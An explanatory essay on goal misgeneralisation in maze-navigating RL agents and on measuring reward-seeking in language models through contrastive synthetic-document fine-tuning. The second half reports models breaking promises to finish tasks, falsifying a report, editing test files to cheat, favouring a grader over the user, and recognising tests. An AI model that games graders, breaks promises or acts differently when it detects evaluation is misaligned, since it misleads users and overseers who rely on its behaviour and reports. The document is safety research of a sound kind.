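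They built simpler mazes, 5 by 5 squares, in which both shapes were visible and the colours were pure. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. They tested each agent on 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object sometimes bumps into the other. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so a rate of 80% counts as a full preference.

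Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the 2022 result does not depend on the line being hard to see. A few had no preference but still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, a difference due only to the random seed.

### Yellow as red plus green

The likely reason is that the picture reaches the network as three separate grids of brightness, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full brightness in both red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

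| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

Either grid is enough to find the training line. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks exactly the same in that grid as the training line did. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent choice between colour and shape mostly comes from an arbitrary choice of grid. But the gem is as bright as the green line in the green grid, so if an agent using that grid reliably prefers the line, shape must also have some influence.

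To check the explanation, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, because the original background textures favoured some colours over others. These agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other.

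Another result does not fit, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain it. They trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents chose each. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red grid, so agents that looked for a line only in that grid should have chosen it.

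Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Researchers who train only a handful of agents would probably never see such an agent.

### Twelve goals and 276 choices

One pair of objects can't show whether agents generally favour colour or shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tested many more. Each of their 8-by-8 mazes contained a goal object that was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

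They trained one agent on each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one for each of the four shapes in red and in black. They left out blue in this second stage because it occupies one colour grid, as red does, and so should behave like red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

For the tests, the researchers added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that no goal had. This made 4 colours and 6 shapes, which give 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

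To summarise the choices, they used *Elo scores*, which chess players use for rankings. Each object gets a score V, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose an agent's scores are 400 for a red cross, 200 for a red ring and 0 for a blue ring. It should choose the red cross over the red ring 76% of the time, the red ring over the blue ring 76% of the time, and the red cross over the blue ring 91% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third. No scores would fit an agent that had the first two preferences but usually chose the blue ring over the red cross. Reaching neither object counts as another option, with a score of zero.

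Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents had seen only one rewarded object at a time, so nothing in training required their choices between two objects to be this consistent.

Consistent choices alone don't show that an agent compares objects by their value to it, because a network that just headed for the reddest patch of the screen would also choose consistently.

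### Earlier goals and later ones

To score a feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that had it. In the three-object example, red would score (400 + 200) / 2 = 300 and ring would score (200 + 0) / 2 = 100.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black goals mostly chose objects by shape.

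Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The second stage hadn't trained it to avoid the old goal, since the two goals never appeared together. Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more of the test objects, although most agents ignored most objects.

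When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. After training on a red diamond, further training on a red cross strengthened the preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone. The agent already went to red things, so it could earn the reward without learning about crosses. The training curves support this explanation. Performance usually dropped and then recovered when the goal changed, but for some pairs with a shared feature it did not drop.

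Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. After an animal learns that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later appears with the tone.

Networks can also become worse at learning anything new as training goes on. That can't fully explain this result, because the comparison agents also had two stages of training and learned the new feature much better when their goals had nothing in common.

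The order of training matters when goals share a feature. Crosses often had much less influence if they first appeared in the second goal. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

A *policy gradient* method trains an agent by adjusting its weights in the direction that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Brown and Young's agents have 4.8 million weights. Their *latent policy gradient* model applies the same idea to ten numbers per agent, which they call latent variables, to predict what the agent will prefer:

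1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The two features it has are 1 and the others are 0.
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent as v = φ · Sw. The list w holds the ten latent variables. The matrix S describes how readily each feature gains value, and how training on one feature changes the value of others.
3. Turn values into choices. With two objects, the probability of reaching A is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither. With the goal alone, it is p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
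4. Simulate a stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each of which raises J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
5. For a second stage, keep the w from the first and repeat step 4 with the new goal.

The first term of J favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is 50%, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Each step changes w in proportion to

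(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The change shrinks to zero when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ. Learning then stops, even if one of the goal's features has gained hardly any value.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects in the experiments. Suppose that features do not affect one another, that all values start at zero, and that a goal needs a total value of 3. Crosses gain value twice as fast as red, blue or diamonds. The goal's two features together gain whatever value it still lacks, split in proportion to their rates.

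| Training | Cross | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1.5 at the start of the second stage because it is red. Of the 1.5 left to learn, the cross gets 1, which is half its value in the first row, and red gets 0.5. The fourth row shows that reversing the order gives different values. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the cross gets its full value and the diamond keeps its earlier value.

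Brown and Young prove that training on one goal alone until learning stops makes the smallest change to w that gives the goal its required value. Old preferences persist because removing them would take a larger change than necessary.

### How well the simulation predicts choices

The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in S, plus τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted these to the choices of 298 agents, including 190 they had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. All agents share the same numbers, so the predictions for two agents can differ only because their training differed.

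The table compares the model with simpler versions of itself. The error is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
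| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column of errors is the harder test, because the model had to predict the effect of a second stage without having been fitted to any second-stage data. Its error was still half that of equal guessing. Holding out a quarter of the training histories raised the first-column error only slightly, to 0.153, so overfitting is not a serious concern.

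Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages had little effect on them. The order does affect preferences, but it explains little of their overall variation.

The full model predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. The figure is 79.0% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.7% for Elo scores, which had the advantage of using the agent's choices on other pairs.

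Some of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Such a model can't describe an agent that pursues red crosses but ignores both blue crosses and red rings. When Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125 if the values had to be sums and 0.092 if every object could have its own value.

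### Colour in 2022 and shape in 2026

The fitted model also helps to reconcile the yellow gem with the later results. It estimates how strongly each feature of a goal drives the agent's later choices:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Shapes are stronger on average, but red and blue are both stronger than diamond. An agent can therefore follow colour after training on one object and shape after training on another. Yellow may simply be stronger than a thin diagonal line, though Brown and Young tested neither.

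The 2022 agent also had less chance to learn the shape, since its objects often covered only a few pixels, whereas each square in the 2026 mazes was 16 by 16 pixels. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in the simplified 2023 mazes could see both shapes and still chose the gem over the red line.

Image classifiers have favoured colour in some studies and shape in others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), networks learned to label simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. When these cues disagreed in the test pictures, three types of network overwhelmingly followed colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule, such as one based on colour, than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple rule.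 This explanation fits the result with the yellow gem but not the strong preference for crosses.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite in a network trained on ImageNet. They showed it a picture of an object, a second picture that matched the object's shape and a third that matched its colour, then checked which match produced activations more similar to those for the first picture. The shape match did in 68% of cases on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Brown and Young cite this as agreeing with their result, but the support is weak because the training data differed. Cars and cups come in many colours, so shape was probably the more useful cue in ImageNet, whereas colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in the mazes.

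Ritter and colleagues also found that the preference for shape varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond could partly be due to chance. Their averages over many agents are more reliable. They also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and the ranking of features might differ in other networks.

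### What a choice leaves open

A red cross and a red ring differ only in shape. If an agent consistently prefers one of them, it uses shape. The yellow gem and the red line differ in both colour and shape, so that test can show only which feature outweighs the other. The agent that chose the gem may have used shape as well. Offering it a yellow gem and a yellow line would test this directly.

Even a well-designed pair tests only the features the researcher has thought of. "Yellow" seemed a natural description of what the 2022 agent was following, but some agents in the replication were apparently following brightness in the green grid. The ten latent variables have the same limitation. Brown and Young fitted them to choices without examining the networks, so a good fit does not show that a network stores separate values for red and crosses.

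*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes how different an agent's internals can look from what its choices suggest. The agent had learned a game in which it must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time, so a choice test would give the blue key the highest score.

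The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, but with different strengths. Activations were strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time. This may be because the higher activations resembled those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. If so, the preference for blue partly reflects how far the agent has got in the sequence.

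Most of the added amounts pushed the network outside its normal range. Setting activations to zero is gentler and more convincing because zero is within that range. When the researcher did this in three of the maze's four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

Brown and Young's agents would suit activation patching between two mazes that differ only in the colour of one object. This could show where in the network colour has its effect and whether shape has its effect in the same place.

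## Language models trained with rewards: what the grader wants or what the user wants

In the mazes, the goal object's colour and shape always appeared together, so the reward could not favour one over the other. A similar ambiguity arises when language models are trained with *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually an automated process, such as a set of tests for a computer program. If it works well, the program that scores highest is also the one the user needs, so we can't tell from high scores whether the model is trying to serve the user or to please the grader.

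Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or only to avoid being retrained. A model that has learned good habits and never considers the grader is not a reward-seeker, however well it scores.

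To test a case where the user's request conflicted with what a grader rewarded, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This example was chosen as an illustration. Counting such cases by reading a model's written reasoning is unreliable. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of the transcripts contained such an action without any reasoning about a grader.

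### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The obvious experiment is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and users another. But the model may not believe it, or may suspect a test and give whatever answer it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact:

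1. Choose a habit of programming style with two opposite forms, such as single or double quotation marks around text.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one form and another authority prefers the opposite.
3. Have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority.
4. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
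5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each form appears.

The other two habits were whether to build lists in one compact line or in a loop, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of the habits has a right answer. The authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, European Union law. In one invented document, an aviation regulator demands explicit loops in certified software.

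The documents describe only what the authorities reward or prefer, never what AI models do, so a model could not simply have imitated AI models described in them.

### Why the documents need two authorities

The method failed in early experiments, where the documents described only one authority. The researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured compact lists, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote compact lists.

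A simplified calculation shows how setting two authorities against each other helps. Let g be how strongly the model follows the grader's preference and u how strongly it follows the users'. Suppose that a model which learns only the grader's preference assumes that users share it. The difference between the two copies is then

documents about the grader only: 2 × (g + u)

documents that set the grader against users: 2 × (g − u)

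| Model | g | u | Grader only | Grader against users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the grader | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows only users | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Follows both equally | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that uses only documents about the grader can't distinguish a model that tries to do what its users want from a reward-seeker. Contrasting these documents with ones about users separates the two, but it measures only how much weight the model gives to the grader relative to users. If the result rises during training, the model may be giving more weight to the grader or less to users.

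The actual measurement, the *contrastive gap*, compares rates in log-odds:

gap = ln[r₁ / (1 − r₁)] − ln[r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

Here r₁ is how often a form appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite, and r₂ is how often the same form appears when the preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. Log-odds give more weight to changes in forms whose rates are close to 0% or 100%, where there is little room for change. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as 1.65, while a rise from 48% to 52% counts as 0.16.

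### Four versions from one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a run that trained its abilities but included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three habits, two directions and the six possible pairs of four authorities. They tested every copy on 14 sets of programming tasks.

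The average gap between the grader and the other three authorities grew from the early to the late version, while the gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The model is unlikely to have merely come to give users less weight, because the grader also gained relative to EU law, and users lost little relative to the authorities other than the grader.

The stable pairs are weaker evidence against another explanation, that later versions are better at absorbing the documents and acting on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the gaps without the grader as near zero. Suppose the early version had a gap of 0.5 in favour of the grader and no gap between users and EU law. If a later version acted on every taught belief three times as strongly, the first gap would grow to 1.5 and the second would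 stay at zero. The model would look more inclined to side with the grader even though its relative preferences had not changed. The researchers examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning helps a model remember the documents, and concluded that neither adequately explains the rise.

The trend was also uneven. It was clear on short Python exercises and a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on tasks with an ethical dilemma and a set of longer exercises. For every pair that included the grader, they estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average over all 14 sets increased. This estimate accounts for chance in sampling the model's answers but not for variation between training runs, because they had only one run.

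### Breaking a promise to finish the task

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set said the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

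| Version of o3 | Promises broken: grader rewards finishing | Promises broken: grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The early and late versions differed in the same way in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

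The 78-point difference would show that the late version's honesty depended on the grader's preference even if the model never believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted tasks finished dishonestly. In that case, the model would have seen the leadership as favouring honesty under both sets of documents, and the experiment would not have been a fair contest between two authorities. But the grader's preference would then be the only difference between the two copies.

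### Whether the lesson changes the pupil

Training on millions of words of invented documents changes the model, so conclusions drawn from the trained copies may not apply to the original. The promise experiment shows that the documents had side effects. Both copies of the early version broke far fewer promises than the early version had before this training, even the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest.

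The 87% rate of broken promises in one late copy was close to the late version's original rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make the model more dishonest. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. Both copies read about honesty, so a general increase in honesty can't explain the difference between them, and neither percentage on its own describes how the original model behaves.

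A side effect that differs between the two copies would be more serious. For example, the documents about the grader might be more believable than those about users. The researchers matched the documents for number, length, tone and structure, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out every difference. They argue that a fixed bias can't explain a change between versions of o3, because every version received the same documents. This is persuasive unless later versions respond to the bias more strongly. The researchers also did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after they received the documents.

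To check that the method measures what it should, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gap always favoured the authority that the copy had learned to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, because the original model had favoured the grader and training had not fully reversed that preference. A change in the gap is therefore better evidence of what a model learned in training than the gap's sign.

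A harder check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to *reward-hack*, or cheat to get a high score. The models had learned to edit the files containing the tests for their programs, a trick the documents never mentioned. The table gives the average difference in favour of the grader for compact lists, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
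|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's independent impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and did so more openly, which fits the larger increase. Both checks support the method, but neither shows that it would detect a subtler tendency in an ordinary model.

Negative results are hard to interpret. Models could often recall the taught facts when asked directly but not during a task, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have affected its behaviour enough to reveal it.

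### Why varied training may not help

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels made the agent less likely to ignore it, because an agent that only ran right then lost rewards. Varying the training tasks in a similar way should also work against a language model's narrow tricks, such as skipping any test that looks difficult. It is less promising against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on every task, however varied.

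Choosing tasks by regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose for game agents, has the same limit. A perfect reward-seeker always earns the best possible reward, so it has zero regret on every task. If a reward-seeker misjudges the grader, training will correct its beliefs about the grader but may not change its aim.

Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis, based on a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

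Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of practice to divide equally among its tasks. A trick that works on only one task succeeds at a rate of n / (n + 10) after n rounds on that task. A general strategy takes ten times as many rounds to learn, with a success rate of n / (n + 100), but here n counts rounds on all tasks.

| Number of different tasks | Rounds per task | Special tricks | General strategy |
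|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 | 100 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 91% |

With more than ten tasks, the general strategy earns more reward than the tricks, so training will tend to reinforce it. The example assumes a fixed number of practice rounds. If that number grew with the number of tasks, adding tasks would not put the tricks at this disadvantage.

In the more detailed model in *Physics of RL*, a language model sometimes reasons about its reward (reward-seeking) and sometimes relies on skills specific to the task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, so it gets more practice and improves faster. Practice on one task also helps on similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking could take over even when it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough, and the rarer it was, the more varied the training had to be.

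This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results on average than the specific skills do, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well. Either assumption could be false. One reader objected that reasoning about reward may be extra work on top of the skills a task requires anyway. A model that must write a correct program gains little from also thinking about who will check it. *Physics of RL* itself calls some of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small, specially trained language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it across different training set-ups and models.

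Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of trying to do what the user asked. Varied tasks therefore favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but they give no advantage to pleasing the grader over serving the user, or the reverse. When the grader mistakenly rewards something the user would not want, a model that tries to please the grader earns more reward than one that tries to serve the user. A better grader shrinks this advantage, but even a perfect one would only make the two strategies earn equal reward.

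The o3 results fit the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but they do not test the prediction about task variety. The four versions differ in how much training they had, and nobody varied the range of tasks while holding the amount of training fixed.

### Signs that a situation is a test

A language model may also learn to notice when someone is testing it. In a safety test, the reasons to behave well usually appear alongside signs of a test, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. A model that behaves well there may be responding to the reasons or to the signs, just as an agent that reaches a yellow line may be following its colour or its shape.

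A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a student who realises that a question will be on the exam may give the same answer anyway. OpenAI researchers use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the story of the task. They contrast this with the narrower question of whether a model acts more aligned because it knows it is in an alignment evaluation.

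In its written reasoning, one of the late o3 copies recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated a broken promise as a serious failure, and considered whether the task was a test of honesty. It concluded that the task could not be one, because an honest answer would fail the grader's tests of the program, and then broke its promise. This reasoning suggests that it would have kept the promise if it had concluded that the grader was checking for honesty. But written reasoning does not always match the cause of an action, and the researchers selected this transcript too.

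Recognition can also make a model look better than it is. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, one model chose the users' side because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Judged only by their choices, the models would both appear to put people ahead of the grader, although the first was explicitly trying to please the grader.

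### Suppressing the model's awareness of a grader

Two of Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on its models, contain evidence from inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's activations. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. This shows that Opus 4.8 sometimes encodes the presence of a grader, but not that the encoding changes its behavior.

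The card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) reports that probes on the model's activations could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit for reward from those that were hard to exploit, and that the difference became clearer over training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

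The change in behaviour is evidence that later computation responds to this representation. The lower reward is harder to interpret, because the model would get less reward if it stopped tailoring its work to the grader, but also if the steering had generally impaired it. Højmark and colleagues' short summary doesn't give the size of the effect or compare it with other directions. In their shorter account, they describe the Anthropic results as evidence of awareness of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

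Steering a model away from a representation of "this is a test" requires the same controls as other steering, such as random directions of the same size. Those controls would not reveal every mistake. Test scenarios are often both artificial and dangerous, so a direction calculated from them may also represent danger, and suppressing it could make the model worse at recognising harm.

Researchers could check for this by applying the same suppression to harmful requests that look like ordinary use. If the model becomes equally willing to help with those, the direction represents more than test recognition. If its behaviour changes only in scenarios it would normally recognise as tests, recognition is the better explanation. Researchers would also need to confirm that the model can still do ordinary tasks, since a confused model may break rules by accident.

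Researchers could test this without steering by using contrastive beliefs. They would teach one copy of a model that a certain kind of task is always a test, teach another that it is always real work, and give both the same task. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method for other tendencies that are hard to measure because models recognise tests. They also warn that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.
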